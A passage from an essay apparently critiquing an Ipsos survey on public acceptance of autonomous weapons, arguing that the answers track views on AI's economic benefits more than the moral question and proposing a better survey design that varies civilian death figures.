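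The survey also asked whether people object on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. Those who did were less willing to accept the autonomous system. But believing that AI is good for society, for example that it will help the economy grow, predicted acceptance about four times as strongly. Whether AI makes a country richer has no obvious bearing on whether it should be allowed to kill people, so the survey answers seem to be a poor guide to the moral question.

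Public opinion can still show whether a treaty would be popular, and citizens are entitled to tell their own army to accept more danger for a principle they believe in. They have less right to accept that danger on behalf of foreign civilians, who bear much of the risk and don't get a vote.

Ipsos didn't mention civilian deaths in its survey, so the results don't show what people think of the choice between 10 deaths and 6. A better survey would give people both figures, then change the 6 to 9 and to 1 to see when they changed their minds. It would also include people who live within range of such weapons, such as people in Ukraine, where Ipsos surveyed nobody.
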